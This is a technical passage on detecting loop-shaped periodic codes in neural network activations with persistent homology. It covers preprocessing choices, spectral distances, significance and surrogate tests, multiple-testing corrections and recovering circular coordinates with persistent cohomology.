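The alternative is to treat every prompt as a point, as *Tracking Representation Dynamics* does with 250 prompts per condition. This avoids cancellation but keeps the noise, and a resulting loop may have nothing to do with the numbers. *HOLE* (2025), which uses persistent homology to study how networks separate classes, notes that a loop describes the shape of a single class's cloud rather than its separation from other classes. In a cloud of number prompts, a loop may similarly lie entirely within the activations for one number. Four prompt templates can also create a loop if they shift the activations towards the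 corners of a square. Subtracting each template's mean removes such shifts, and listing the numbers and templates along the detected loop shows whether template shifts caused it.

### Centring, scaling and the choice of distance

Subtracting the mean activation from all points leaves Euclidean distances unchanged, but it affects cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Suppose the centre of a circular code lies ten radii from the origin. If this offset is perpendicular to the plane of the circle, the angles between points are small, but the directions of the points still form a ring. If the offset lies in the plane, the near and far sides of the circle lie in the same directions from the origin, so the loop vanishes unless the activations are centred first.

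Centring can also make cosine distance produce a false loop. Cosine distance ignores the length of a vector, which is equivalent to moving every point onto a sphere of radius 1. In two dimensions that sphere is a circle, so after centring, any cloud that surrounds its mean becomes a ring. The averages in the Pizza algorithm, which fill a disc, would appear as a circle. Comparing the result with Euclidean distance on the same two dimensions reveals the error.

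There is still a case for cosine distance, because in most transformers each layer rescales the residual stream to a standard length before using it, so direction matters more than length. But its death-to-birth ratios aren't comparable with Euclidean ones. For vectors of length 1, cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance, which squares the ratio. Ten points evenly spaced around a circle have a ratio of 9.47 instead of 3.08.

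Researchers can also scale each coordinate to the same variance. This prevents a few large coordinates from dominating the distances, but it gives coordinates that contain only noise as much weight as those that carry the code. If a bar appears only with this scaling, or depends on one or two unscaled coordinates, the result is due to the choice of scaling.

### How many principal components to keep

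Principal component analysis is the usual way to reduce the number of dimensions. *Topological Steering* (2026) compares two sets of language model activations. It stacks them, computes one set of components for both, and keeps 32 by default, so that both sets lie in the same space. Its stated reason for reducing the dimensions is that persistent homology is intractable with 4,096. This isn't convincing, because once the distances between points are computed, the rest of the computation uses only those distances. In timings by Damrich and colleagues, computing the distances between 1,000 points took about 0.01 seconds, and computing the barcode took 12 seconds. Noise is a better reason to reduce the dimensions.

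However, the reduction removes no noise if the cloud has too few points. Ten points span at most nine dimensions, so keeping up to 32 components preserves all their distances exactly. One solution is to compute the components from many individual prompts and then project the ten averages onto them.

Keeping just two or three components also removes noise, provided that the circle is among them. By a standard result of random-matrix theory, the leading components of n points pick up a circle of radius R roughly when

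R²/(2σ²) > √(d/n).

For ten points in 4,096 dimensions and R = 1, this holds up to σ ≈ 0.16. Above that, the leading components mostly reflect noise. Even without noise, they capture whatever varies most, which may be the prompt format or the size of the number rather than the periodic part.

The number of components kept also matters for a noiseless code. The ten-digit code from the previous section, with periods 5 and 2 at half amplitude, has a ratio of 3.08 in its first two components, 1.62 in three and 1.51 in all five. A researcher who tries several values and reports the highest ratio will therefore keep two components and discard the weaker periods. Damrich and colleagues tested different numbers of components on three noisy datasets with known loops. Keeping too many retained noise, and keeping fewer than the data's true dimension also gave poor results. In real applications the true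 dimension is usually unknown.

#### Normalised components

Hiraoka and colleagues propose normalised principal component analysis, which divides each retained component by its standard deviation so that all have equal variance. They prove that the births and deaths then stay within a bounded distance of those in the noise-free barcode as d grows. Births and deaths computed from raw distances instead grow without limit.

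In the theorem's limit, the compressed cloud becomes almost indistinguishable from one computed from noise alone, so the theorem doesn't show that the method recovers the true loop. With s components, the expected squared distance between two points of such a noise cloud is 2s, however far apart the original points were. Hiraoka and colleagues conclude that the original geometry is lost. They took 500 random points from a square and added noise in up to 10,000 dimensions. After normalisation, the bars stayed in a fixed range but did not converge to the true barcode.

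Normalisation is also risky for periodic codes, because it makes weak periods as strong as dominant ones. In the ten-digit code, it lowers the ratio from 1.51 to 1.15. Damrich and colleagues found that normalisation had no consistent benefit over ordinary principal components.

### Spectral distances

Damrich and colleagues recommend replacing Euclidean distance with spectral distances on a nearest-neighbour graph. Noise makes all Euclidean distances similar, but the nearest neighbours of a point still tend to be its true neighbours. The graph therefore joins two points by an edge if either is among the k nearest neighbours of the other. Spectral distances use random walks on this graph, which take account of all routes between two points. The length of the shortest path is less reliable, because a single wrong edge across the circle creates a shortcut.

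One of them, effective resistance, starts from the average number of steps H(i, j) that a random walker needs to get from point i to point j. The basic version is

(H(i, j) + H(j, i)) / (sum of all degrees),

where the degree of a point is its number of edges. On large graphs this quantity depends almost entirely on the degrees of the two points. Damrich and colleagues therefore use a corrected version, which for an unweighted graph subtracts 1/dᵢ + 1/dⱼ, less 2/(dᵢdⱼ) if an edge joins the points. Diffusion distance compares where two walkers are likely to be after t steps if one starts at i and the other at j.

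Diffusion distance and corrected effective resistance both emphasise patterns that vary slowly across the graph. These patterns are eigenvectors of the graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix built from its edges and degrees, and slower patterns have smaller eigenvalues μ. Diffusion distance weights each pattern by (1 − μ)ᵗ, and corrected effective resistance weights it by (1 − μ)/√μ. On a ring, the two slowest non-constant patterns are the cosine and sine of the angle around it, so both weightings emphasise the circle and suppress local noise.

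The benchmark used a circle, two linked circles, a circle pinched into the outline of a pair of glasses, a sphere and a torus. Damrich and colleagues placed 1,000 points on each shape, embedded them in up to 50 dimensions and added noise with σ up to 0.35. For a shape with one loop, their score was the difference in persistence between the longest and second-longest bars, divided by the persistence of the longest. They set the score to zero if every bar's persistence ratio was below 1.25.

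For the circle in 50 dimensions, the score with Euclidean distance fell to zero at σ ≈ 0.2, while spectral distances stayed close to a perfect score up to σ = 0.3. At σ = 0.25, Euclidean distance found no loop beyond about 30 dimensions. Spectral distances failed only in more than ten times as many dimensions. The torus was an exception. Effective resistance did no better than Euclidean distance there, and diffusion distance did badly, though both spectral distances did well when the torus had more points. No method found a persistent loop on the sphere, which has none.

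The benchmark chose every method's settings using the known right answer. This probably didn't favour the spectral methods, since it tried only two settings for effective resistance and four for diffusion, compared with 24 for distance-to-measure.

Damrich and colleagues also tested six sets of gene-activity measurements from single cells, all known to contain cycles. The malaria data cover 5,156 genes in 1,787 cells and should show two loops. Persistent homology did not detect them using correlation distance alone, but it did using either spectral distance, with scores above 0.9. In several other cases, the longest bar belonged to an implausible loop, which the researchers recognized only after drawing it. They have no proof that spectral distances overcome high-dimensional noise, and they suggest neural network activations as a future application.

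These results don't carry over directly to small number codes. The main experiments used k = 15 or 100, but with ten digits, k = 15 joins every point to every other, which makes all spectral distances equal and removes any loop. With k = 2, the graph has at least as many edges as points, so it contains a closed path whatever the data. The choice of k can also change the topology of a helix. On the helix with a rise of 0.1 per integer, k = 2 joins nearly every number only to its predecessor and successor, but k = 4 also joins it to the numbers ten away. A result that holds for only one value of k therefore deserves little trust. Spectral distances are better suited to clouds with hundreds or thousands of points.

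The visualisation methods UMAP and t-SNE also start from nearest neighbours and draw the points in a few dimensions. They performed better than Euclidean distance on average in the gene data, but UMAP broke the surface of a noiseless sphere into fragments with many false loops between them. Such plots can suggest a loop, but a barcode computed from a plot describes the plot's shape, which may differ from the shape of the original activations.

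### Removing the trend and isolating a period

Researchers can fit a straight line in n to each coordinate and subtract it. This restores the full circle of an ideal helix, but it can also create a loop from a code that never repeats.

Suppose the code for a number is the point (x, x², x³), where x rises from −1 to 1 as the number grows. Distances from any point on this curve grow steadily in both directions along it, so its Rips complex never has a loop. Subtracting the linear trend leaves the curve (0, x² − 1/3, x³ − 3x/5), which crosses itself where x = ±0.77. With 100 evenly spaced points, the resulting loop has a persistence ratio above 7. The code represents only the size of the number, and the loop comes from the curvature of the original curve. The new curve goes around the loop once, whereas a code with a period of 10 would go around ten times for the numbers 0 to 99.

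Isolating a single period is riskier still, because it produces a ring from pure noise when there are many more dimensions than numbers. The usual procedure fits cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T) to the activations and projects the points onto the two fitted directions. This separates periods whose loops obscure one another. But for N random activations in d dimensions, the projection is also a circle, with a scatter of about √(N/(2d)) of its radius in each direction. For 100 numbers in 4,096 dimensions, the scatter is about 11 per cent of the radius, whatever the period.

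The fitted plane needs to be tested on numbers left out of the fit. New prompts containing the same numbers aren't enough, because random differences between numerals recur in every prompt. For period 10, the test numbers also need last digits that were left out of the fit. Otherwise, a code that assigns an unrelated vector to each of the ten last digits would pass.

In modular addition, researchers can group neurons by frequency instead, which has the same selection problem if they choose the neurons and test for a loop on the same inputs. *On the geometry and topology of representations* also relabels the inputs to suit each neuron. For a neuron of frequency 17 modulo 59, it multiplies both inputs by 7, so that consecutive labels become neighbours on the circle. This makes plots easier to compare but, like any relabelling, doesn't affect the barcode.

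### Subsampling and the order of steps

Large clouds may need subsampling because computation time grows quickly with the number of points. Damrich and colleagues found that doubling a noiseless circle from 1,000 to 2,000 points raised the time from 12 to 117 seconds. *Tracking Representation Dynamics* draws 64 subsamples of 160 points from each cloud of 250. Two subsamples share about 102 points on average, so their agreement is a poor guide to how the result would vary with new prompts.

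When subsampling, removing prompts is safer than removing numbers. Ten digits evenly spaced around a circle form a loop with a death-to-birth ratio of 3.08. Removing two neighbouring digits lowers the ratio to 1.18, because the loop doesn't close until the distance threshold spans the gap. Choosing points as far apart as possible covers the cloud more evenly but favours outliers. Spectral distances are better computed on the full cloud before subsampling, because the graph they are based on needs dense data.

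Researchers should settle all these choices before testing for a loop, if necessary by trying them on separate data. They then have to repeat every step on the null data, the artificial clouds without a periodic code used for comparison, including fitting new components, trends and planes to each cloud. If they isolate period 10 in the real activations and reuse that plane for the null clouds, the plane is fitted only to the real data, and even random activations can appear to contain a significant loop. Refitting the plane produces rings in the null clouds too, so the test measures whether the real loop is more prominent than those rings.

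## Testing whether a loop is more than chance

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, for example that the activations are random draws from a bell-shaped distribution. It then computes a p-value, the probability of a bar at least as long as the observed one if that hypothesis is true. Tests differ in their null hypotheses and in how many points they need. Two of the best-known can't handle sets as small as the seven weekdays or the ten digits. Uncited figures are again our own calculations for idealised codes.

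### Confidence bands

Fasy, Lecci and colleagues (2013), in *Confidence sets for persistence diagrams*, treat the points as a random sample from an unknown shape M. They look for a number c such that the bottleneck distance between the sample's barcode and M's barcode exceeds c with a probability of at most 5 per cent. A bar with a persistence of 2c or less may then have no counterpart in M. In a persistence diagram, these bars lie in a band along the diagonal. The null hypothesis for each bar is that M has no corresponding loop, and they reject it only for bars above the band.

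For point clouds, Fasy and colleagues find c by subsampling. They draw many subsamples of b of the n points and, for each, record the largest distance from any point in the full cloud to its nearest point in the subsample. They set c to twice the distance that only 5 per cent of subsamples exceed. If n is large and b is small compared with n/ln n, the error rate is at most 5 per cent plus a term of order (b/n)^(1/4).

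The proof assumes that the points are independent draws exactly on M, that M is a smooth closed shape without edges, and that no part of it is too sparsely sampled. Number codes don't meet these assumptions, because the ten digits are a complete set rather than a random sample of a circle, and noise moves activations off any smooth shape.

The test also cannot find a loop in so few points. If ten digits lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, any subsample that omits a digit is at least 0.618 away from it, so c is at least 1.24 and only bars with a persistence above 2.47 count. Fasy and colleagues measure scale by the radius of balls around the points, and on that scale the circle's bar has a persistence of only 0.64. The test would also miss the loop formed by a hundred evenly spaced numbers. Their bar would count only if 95 per cent of subsamples omitted no more than six points in a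 row, but almost every subsample of 20 omits a longer run. *An introduction to Topological Data Analysis* (2017) notes that confidence sets based on stability are often too cautious.

The bootstrap, a related technique, draws n points with replacement from a cloud of n points. Applied directly to ten digits, it would leave out 3.5 of them on average, so it would mostly measure the effect of missing digits. Fasy and colleagues apply it to a smoothed density instead. They replace each point with a small bump, add up the bumps, and then lower a threshold, tracking the loops in the region where the total exceeds it. The bootstrap estimates the largest error in this density, which limits the error in its barcode.

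Outliers barely affect the density method, but it needs density values on a grid. Ten grid lines per axis in 20 dimensions would give 10²⁰ grid points, so the method is practical only for two or three principal components. *On the Bootstrap for Persistence Diagrams and Landscapes* (2013) also leaves open how to determine the power of such a test, the probability that it detects a loop that exists.

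### A universal formula for random bars

Bobrowski and Skraba (2022), in *On the Universality of Random Persistence Diagrams*, propose a test that needs no resampling. They conjecture that the persistence ratios of chance loops follow the same law for almost any random cloud, once we adjust for their typical size. Let R be a bar's persistence ratio. For the Rips complex, they compute

ℓ = ln ln R − (mean of ln ln R over all bars) − 0.5772,

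where 0.5772 is the Euler–Mascheroni constant. The null hypothesis is that ℓ follows the left-skewed Gumbel distribution, which gives the p-value

p = exp(−e^ℓ).

A diagram with m bars involves m tests, so Bobrowski and Skraba apply the Bonferroni correction and call a bar significant at the 5 per cent level only if its p-value is below 0.05/m.

The double-logarithm formula simplifies to p = exp(−0.561 × ln R / G), where G is the geometric mean of ln R over all bars in the diagram. The test therefore compares each bar only with the others in the same barcode. With only one bar, G equals ln R, so p is always e^(−0.561), or 0.57. Seven weekdays in a perfect heptagon produce a single bar and get p = 0.57, the same value as seven weekdays whose only loop barely persists.

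The test is still unreliable with two bars. To be significant, the longer bar needs an ln R about 43 times that of the shorter one. Since the ratio for seven points can't exceed 2.30, the shorter bar's ratio would have to be below 1.02. Rounding errors can also create a tiny extra bar where two distances should be equal. If that bar has a ratio of 1.000001, the p-value for the heptagon's loop drops from 0.57 to below 10⁻²⁰⁰, even though the points for the weekdays are the same.

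In large diagrams, one real loop hardly affects the average. Bobrowski and Skraba mostly tested clouds of 10,000 to a million points, typically in two to five dimensions. Their data included random samples from spheres and Klein bottles, patches of photographs and a speech recording. Nearly all the clouds matched the Gumbel law. The exceptions were slightly perturbed grids and a random process whose points repel one another. In both, the points are too evenly spaced to form the dense clusters that produce the chance loops with the largest ratios.

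Ideal number codes are evenly spaced too. The torus of all 3,481 pairs modulo 59 has two long bars with a ratio of 16.4 and 3,480 short bars with a ratio of 1.41. The formula gives each long bar p = 0.011, but with 3,482 bars the threshold is 0.000014. A bar would need a ratio of nearly 1,000 to pass, so the test misses both loops of a perfect torus. Noise would make the short bars more like those of a random cloud, but a researcher should check that the short bars match the law before relying on the p-value.

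For large noisy clouds, the test can help distinguish open curves that bend back towards their start from true loops. Bobrowski and Skraba drew 1,000 points from a flat ring of outer radius 1 with a strip cut out of it, which leaves no true loop. When the cut was very narrow, the test often detected a loop anyway. When the cut was about 0.15 wide, it no longer did, although the barcode still tended to have one long bar. For intact rings, the result depended on the size of the hole. In their examples, the loop was significant with an inner radius of 0.4 but not with 0.2.

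#### What mathematicians have proved

The Gumbel law began as a conjecture supported by simulations. In a paper from September 2026, Bobrowski and Škraba (2026), in *A Universal Law of Large Numbers for Extreme Cycles*, prove a related result about the longest chance bar. Suppose a cloud has about n random points in d dimensions. As n grows, the largest persistence ratio among its chance loops approaches

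ln n / (π(d − 1) ln ln n).

This depends only on n and the dimension, not on how the points are distributed. The proof shows that the most likely way to get a large ratio by chance is for a few points to spread evenly around a small circle.

The theorem applies to the Čech complex, which fills a triangle only when the balls around its three corners share a point. It assumes that the points come from a Poisson process, so their number is random, and that their density belongs to one of two broad classes, one of which includes the normal distribution. It also excludes loops that come from the shape of the underlying space. Bobrowski and Škraba conjecture a similar result for the Rips complex, but part of their proof doesn't work for that complex.

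Even a proof for Rips complexes wouldn't provide a cut-off for number codes. For 100 points in the plane, the formula gives a ratio of 0.96, although the ratio can't be below 1. For a million points, it gives 1.7 in the plane and only 0.42 in five dimensions. The theorem describes a limit that realistic clouds are far from reaching, and it doesn't establish how much the longest bar varies from one cloud to the next, which a p-value requires. Hirsch, Lundbye and Otto (2024) prove more detailed results for some cases in *Poisson Approximation of Large-Lifetime Cycles*, such as the positions of long-lived loops on a flat two-dimensional torus. They note that most topological hypothesis tests still rely on simulation or the bootstrap.

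### Comparing two groups of barcodes

Some questions involve many barcodes, for example whether ten trained networks differ from ten untrained ones. Robinson and Turner (2016), in *Hypothesis Testing for Topological Data Analysis*, give a permutation test for this. The null hypothesis is that the group labels are exchangeable, so that any other division of the 20 barcodes into two groups of ten was equally likely. They measure how much the barcodes vary within the groups:

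F = Σ over both groups of [1 / (2n(n − 1))] × Σ D(X, Y)².

Here n is the size of the group, and the inner sum covers all ordered pairs of barcodes X and Y in it. D is the distance between two barcodes under the best matching of their bars. It resembles the bottleneck distance but adds up the squared differences of all bars instead of taking only the largest. If the groups really differ, the true labels give a smaller F than most random relabellings. When Z of N random relabellings give an F at least as small as the observed one, the p-value is

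p = (Z + 1)/(N + 1).

Adding 1 to both numbers prevents a p-value of zero.

This test requires independent barcodes, so ten layers of one network don't count as ten observations. It also requires enough barcodes to reach a small p-value. With three networks per group, there are only 20 labellings, and swapping the two groups doesn't change F, so the exact p-value can't fall below 0.1. Even with more barcodes, the test may miss a real difference. When Robinson and Turner compared circles of radius 1 with pairs of concentric circles of radii 0.9 and 1.1, the versions of F based on bottleneck distance did much worse than the others.

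A significant result shows that the groups differ, not that either has a loop. If training enlarges all activations, every bar grows, and the test can reject the null hypothesis even if neither group has a notable loop. If both groups have the same circle, the test should find no difference. The groups may also differ in ways nobody intended. Robinson and Turner compared brain scans of adults with ADHD and healthy controls, and separately of men and women, and three of their 30 p-values were below 0.01. But about a quarter of the controls were under 20, while nobody in the ADHD group was, and the test did not adjust for age.

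### Surrogate data

For a single small cloud, the practical solution is to generate artificial clouds, called surrogates, under a null model. Researchers choose one number in advance, such as the persistence ratio of the longest bar, and compute it for the real cloud and for N surrogates, repeating every step of the preparation each time. If Z surrogates score at least as high as the real cloud, the p-value is again (Z + 1)/(N + 1). This works for any number of points, but the conclusion depends on what the surrogates have in common with the data:

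| Surrogate | Same as in the real data | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian cloud with matched covariance | expected variance in every direction | all other aspects of shape |
| Shuffled coordinates | the values in each coordinate | how the coordinates go together |
| Random token sets | the trained network | the concept under study |
| Untrained network | architecture and inputs | everything learned |
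| Network trained on shuffled answers | architecture, inputs and training procedure | the arithmetic rule |
| Shuffled number labels | the entire point cloud | only the points' names |

Without matched covariance, a high-dimensional Gaussian cloud has almost equal distances and very short bars, so nearly any activations with a few dominant directions would beat it. To match the covariance, researchers can subtract the mean from the n real points, giving x₁ to xₙ, and make each surrogate point a random mixture

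y = (g₁x₁ + … + gₙxₙ)/√(n − 1),

with a fresh set of standard normal numbers g for every point. This also works when there are more dimensions than points. Rejecting this null model shows only that the cloud isn't Gaussian, and an open 300° arc isn't Gaussian either.

Shuffling coordinates means permuting each coordinate's values among the points, separately for each coordinate. If researchers shuffle the original coordinates, they remove all correlations and again get a cloud with nearly equal distances. Shuffling principal components avoids this because they are already uncorrelated. For a circle, it is also a stricter comparison than a matched Gaussian. About 9 per cent of the shuffled points are expected to land within half the circle's radius of the centre, compared with 22 per cent for the Gaussian, so fewer points fill the middle of chance loops.

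Other token sets can test whether the loop is specific to the concept. For the weekdays, seven arbitrary nouns are a weak control because they have no order. Words for seven military ranks are a stronger control because they have an order but don't wrap around. If the ranks also form a loop, the weekday loop may come from the way the network curves ordered lists in general.

Untrained networks are worth testing because an architecture can produce loops without training. Suppose a network represents the pair (a, b) by adding a random vector for a to an independent random vector for b. In high dimensions, two pairs that share one number are then some distance s apart, and pairs that share neither are about √2 × s apart. At scale s, the pairs (a, b), (a′, b), (a′, b′) and (a, b′) form a square without diagonals, which is a loop. For all pairs modulo 59, the idealised cloud has 58² = 3,364 independent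 loops before any training, with a death-to-birth ratio of 1.41.

A network trained on shuffled answers has to memorise them, because no rule connects them with the inputs. Using such networks as a control takes much more compute than using untrained ones, because at least 19 must be trained to reach p = 0.05. This control is discussed further in the section on modular addition.

Shuffling only the number labels doesn't work as a null model for bars, because the barcode doesn't depend on the labels. Every surrogate has the same barcode as the real data, so Z = N and p = 1 whether the data form a perfect circle or are just noise. Shuffling has an effect only when an earlier step used the labels, such as fitting a plane of period 10, and researchers then have to shuffle before that step. If they averaged over prompts, they have to reassign the labels of individual prompts, because swapping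 whole numbers gives the same averages under different names.

#### The grid-cell torus

Neuroscience has a good example of a complete surrogate test, for the torus of grid-cell activity. In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) recorded 7,671 neurons in three rats and identified six groups of grid cells, called modules. They analysed 65 to 149 cells per module in the open-field recordings. Each point was the activity of all cells in one module at one moment. They reduced the points to six principal components before computing the barcode.

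They then repeated the analysis on 1,000 shuffles in which they randomly rotated each cell's spike times, shifting them in time and moving whatever ran off the end back to the beginning. This preserves a cell's own firing pattern but breaks its alignment with other cells. While the rats explored an open box, all six modules had four bars that outlasted every bar in the 1,000 shuffles (P < 0.001), and their dimensions matched the Betti numbers of a torus, (1,2,1). After a Bonferroni correction for six modules, the p-value is still only about 0.006.

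To explain the short bars, Gardner and colleagues also computed barcodes for ideal tori and simulated networks of grid cells, and found similar short bars in both. The torus appeared in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. One module had no long-lived loops or voids in either sleep stage, perhaps because it had only 72 cells. Another showed no torus in slow-wave sleep until the researchers analysed 69 bursting cells separately. A missing bar may therefore be due to too few cells or a mixture of cell types.

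The shuffle test doesn't show what aligns the cells. di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, found that neural oscillations play a key role in the appearance of the torus. Rotating each cell's spikes separately disrupts both the shared oscillations and the code for position. A surrogate that preserved the oscillations would have been a stricter test of the position code.

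Rotation also doesn't carry over to periodic number codes. Suppose 100 numbers lie on a circle with period 10, and we rotate the sequences of cosine and sine values by independent random amounts. Two of the ten possible relative shifts reproduce the circle, and most others give an ellipse. About a fifth of the surrogates then match the real loop exactly, so we can't expect a p-value below 0.2 even for a perfect code.

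#### Sine waves from smooth data

Principal components can look periodic even when the code isn't. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses Shinn's (2023) warning that intuitive patterns in these components can mislead. Smooth data are a well-known example. If neighbouring numbers have similar activations, the first principal component changes slowly, typically from one extreme at the lowest number to the other at the highest. The second must be uncorrelated with the first but still smooth, so it rises and then falls. Each further component adds another half-wave.

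A random walk shows this exactly. Suppose the activation takes a step of fixed length in a new random direction from each number to the next, in a space with far more dimensions than numbers. The steps are almost perpendicular, so the squared distance between two numbers is proportional to their difference. Over N numbers, the k-th principal component is then proportional to

cos(πk(n + ½)/N).

For the numbers 0 to 99, the first three components have periods of 200, 100 and 67 and account for 61, 15 and 7 per cent of the variance. A Fourier analysis of these components would show clean peaks, even though the code never repeats.

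The full cloud has no loop, because its distances grow steadily with the difference between the numbers, as on a straight line. But a researcher might discard the first component as a trend in size and keep the next two, where the points trace a curve that crosses itself and forms a loop with a persistence ratio above 10. This loop would almost certainly look significant when compared with Gaussian surrogates or shuffled coordinates, since neither preserves the smooth change from one number to the next. The right comparison is with random walks processed in the same way, including the removal of the first component.

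Changing the range of numbers also exposes the artefact. Extending the range from 0–99 to 0–199 doubles the random walk's periods but leaves a true period of 10 unchanged. In the random walk over 100 numbers, the component with period 10 is the twentieth and accounts for only 0.16 per cent of the variance, so a random walk does not explain a strong component with that period.

### Testing many layers and many features

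If researchers test 32 layers, the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/32 = 0.00156. Since N surrogates can't give a p-value below 1/(N + 1), no layer can pass with fewer than 639. Testing five token positions in every layer raises the minimum to 3,199. Choosing between persistence and persistence ratio after seeing the results doubles the number of tests.

Treating the whole search as one test requires fewer surrogates. For each surrogate, researchers find the longest bar in any layer, then compare these maxima with the longest bar in the real network. Nineteen surrogates are enough to reach p = 0.05, although more give a steadier result. The test also accounts for the similarity of neighbouring layers, provided that each surrogate uses the same random token set or untrained network in every layer. If chance bars are typically longer in some layers than in others,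 researchers should rank each value within its own layer before taking the maximum, which requires more surrogates.

#### A search through 1,000 feature clusters

The blog post *Finding Multidimensional Feature Manifolds Using Persistent Homology*, by Siddharth Setlur, gives an example of an analysis without such corrections. Setlur looked for circular features in a GPT-2 family language model using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. He grouped similar directions into 1,000 clusters. For each cluster, he collected tokens that activated it, rebuilt their activations using only that cluster's directions, reduced the results to 20 principal components and computed the barcode.

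He summarised each barcode with two ring scores taken from research on gene activity. Both are high when one loop dominates and lower when other loops are also prominent. The diameter score uses persistence, adjusted for the size of the point cloud, and the ratio score uses persistence ratios.

Setlur took the null distribution from the clusters' own scores, so a p-value only ranks a cluster among the others. About 5 per cent of the 1,000 clusters, or 50, will have p < 0.05 on each score, whether all the clusters contain circles or none do. The published p-values are multiples of 1/201, which suggests that he compared each cluster with 200 scores. If those scores came from 200 of the clusters, about four of the other 800 would beat all of them by chance and get the lowest possible p-value, 0.005. A Bonferroni correction for 1,000 clusters would require p ≤ 0.00005, which would take at least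 19,999 surrogates per cluster.

The individual results weren't convincing either. Cluster 426 had p = 0.005 for the diameter score and 0.045 for the ratio score, but its barcode had three longer bars instead of one. The tokens that activated it most strongly were mainly the beginnings of texts, many starting with "E". In a second search with a different clustering method, three clusters had a ratio score of 2.0000 and a diameter score of 0.0000. These loops are negligible compared with their point clouds and probably come from rounding or almost identical points.

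A better null model would give every cluster its own surrogates, for instance by shuffling its principal components or by combining the same number of randomly chosen dictionary directions. The search would also need a positive control, a known loop it should find. Earlier work had reported a circle of weekdays in GPT-2 and similar arrangements of months and years, but Setlur recovered none of them. He suspects that he sampled too few tokens or that the ready-made autoencoder was unsuitable. Since the search missed these, its failure to find other loops is not evidence that they don't exist.

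## Checking that a loop follows the numbers

A significant bar shows that the activations surround a hole, but not what changes as we go around it, which could be the number, the prompt format or the length of the numeral. Persistent cohomology, which is closely related to persistent homology, assigns each point an angle around the loop, and we can compare these angles with the numbers. Uncited figures are again our own calculations for idealised codes.

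### From a bar to an angle

The method comes from *Persistent Cohomology and Circular Coordinates* (de Silva and Vejdemo-Johansson, 2009). Dmitriy Morozov, who supplied one of the method's algorithms, is a coauthor of the 2011 journal version.

Homology adds up edges, whereas cohomology puts a number on each edge. We can read the number α(ab) as the fraction of a full turn that an angle makes between point a and point b, with the opposite sign for the way back. Around a filled triangle the turns have to cancel:

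α(ab) + α(bc) − α(ac) = 0.

A set of edge numbers that meets this condition is a cocycle. If its turns along a closed path don't add up to zero, that path goes around a hole. Cohomology gives the same bars as homology.

Suppose a network represents arithmetic modulo 7 on a circle of radius 1 with frequency 3, so that the number n lies at 3n/7 of a turn. The numbers' order around the circle is 0, 5, 3, 1, 6, 4, 2. We can recover the angles from the seven vectors in five steps.

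1. **Choose a scale inside the bar.** The bar runs from 0.87 to 1.95. At scale 1.2, only neighbours on the circle share an edge, which gives seven edges and no triangles.
2. **Take a cocycle with prime coefficients.** Barcodes don't exist in general for whole-number coefficients, so the computation uses remainders modulo a prime such as 47. Here the cocycle can be 1 on the step from 2 to 0 and 0 on every other step.
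3. **Lift it to the integers.** We replace each remainder by the nearest whole number to zero, so 46 becomes −1, and check that every triangle still adds up to exactly 0.
4. **Smooth it.** The whole turn now happens on a single edge. We look for a number f at each point that minimises the sum of (α(ab) + f(b) − f(a))² over all edges. The solution spreads the turn evenly, 1/7 per step, and lowers the sum of squares from 1 to 1/7.
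5. **Read off the angle.** The fractional part of f is the angle, in turns.

| Number n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle in turns | 0 | 3/7 | 6/7 | 2/7 | 5/7 | 1/7 | 4/7 |

The angles equal 3n/7, so they show the frequency, which the barcode can't. Adding a constant to all the angles or reversing their direction would give an equally valid answer.

The 0/1 arithmetic used earlier for barcodes is a poor choice here because 1 and −1 are the same in it. If a triangle's turns are 1, −1 and 0, they add up to 0, but after a lift from 0/1 arithmetic they become 1, 1 and 0, which add up to 2. With a larger prime, the lifted turns around some triangles can still add up to a nonzero multiple of the prime. Solving a set of linear equations usually fixes this, though de Silva and Vejdemo-Johansson never needed to do so. The fix can fail if the complex has torsion,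 a kind of twist, but *Density-Robust Spherical Coordinates from Persistent Cohomology* (2026) notes that this affects only finitely many primes, so another prime will work.

The choice of scale and bar matters more in practice. At a small scale some points may have no edges, and *Subsampling, aligning, and averaging to find circular coordinates in recurrent time series* (2024) warns that such points get arbitrary angles. On a noisy circle of 400 points, de Silva and Vejdemo-Johansson used the long bar to recover angles close to the true ones. A short bar at a smaller scale gave an angle that changed mostly around a small gap in the data.

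Smoothing also discards information about spacing. In the ring of seven, as long as only neighbours share an edge, every step would be 1/7 even if the numbers were unevenly spaced, so the angles would show only their order. In larger clouds, dense stretches have more edges, so least squares assigns more of the turn to sparse stretches. *Circular Coordinates for Density-Robust Analysis* (2023) changes the weights in the least-squares problem to counter this.

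### Matching the angle to the number

A useful score for the match between the angles θₙ of N numbers and a code of period T is

R(k) = |(1/N) Σ exp(i(θₙ − 2πkn/T))|.

The score comparing the loop's angle with 2πkn/T is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for unrelated angles. A constant offset doesn't affect it, and a negative k covers loops that run in the opposite direction. In arithmetic modulo p, T is p and we have to try every k from 1 to p − 1. Correlating the angle with 2πn/p alone would give zero for a perfect code whose frequency is neither 1 nor p − 1.

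Trying more frequencies raises the highest score expected by chance. For 97 numbers in random order, the best of the 96 frequencies typically scores about 0.23. A label-permutation test accounts for this. Researchers keep the angles fixed, shuffle the numbers among them, and record the highest R(k) for each shuffle. They then compute the p-value with the same formula as for surrogates. Shuffling the labels changes the match between angle and number but leaves the barcode unchanged.

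Tang and colleagues also report a label-permutation experiment, the control with shuffled training answers described earlier, but it doesn't test whether the angle around an existing loop follows the number.

With few labels, even a perfect match proves little. If direction and offset don't matter, there are (n − 1)!/2 ways to arrange n labels around a circle. That gives 3 arrangements for four labels, 12 for five and 60 for six, so a test with five labels can't reach p = 0.05 even with a frequency fixed in advance. The seven weekdays have 360 arrangements, so a test on them can reach p = 0.003, or 0.008 if we allow every frequency.

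The shuffle also has to preserve the structure of the labels. Suppose the activations for 0 to 99 depend only on the last digit, and the ten digits lie on a ring in random order. For a given frequency, R is typically around 0.3. Shuffling all 100 numbers separately gives an R of only about 0.1, so the random order usually looks significant. Keeping numbers with the same last digit together in the shuffle avoids this error.

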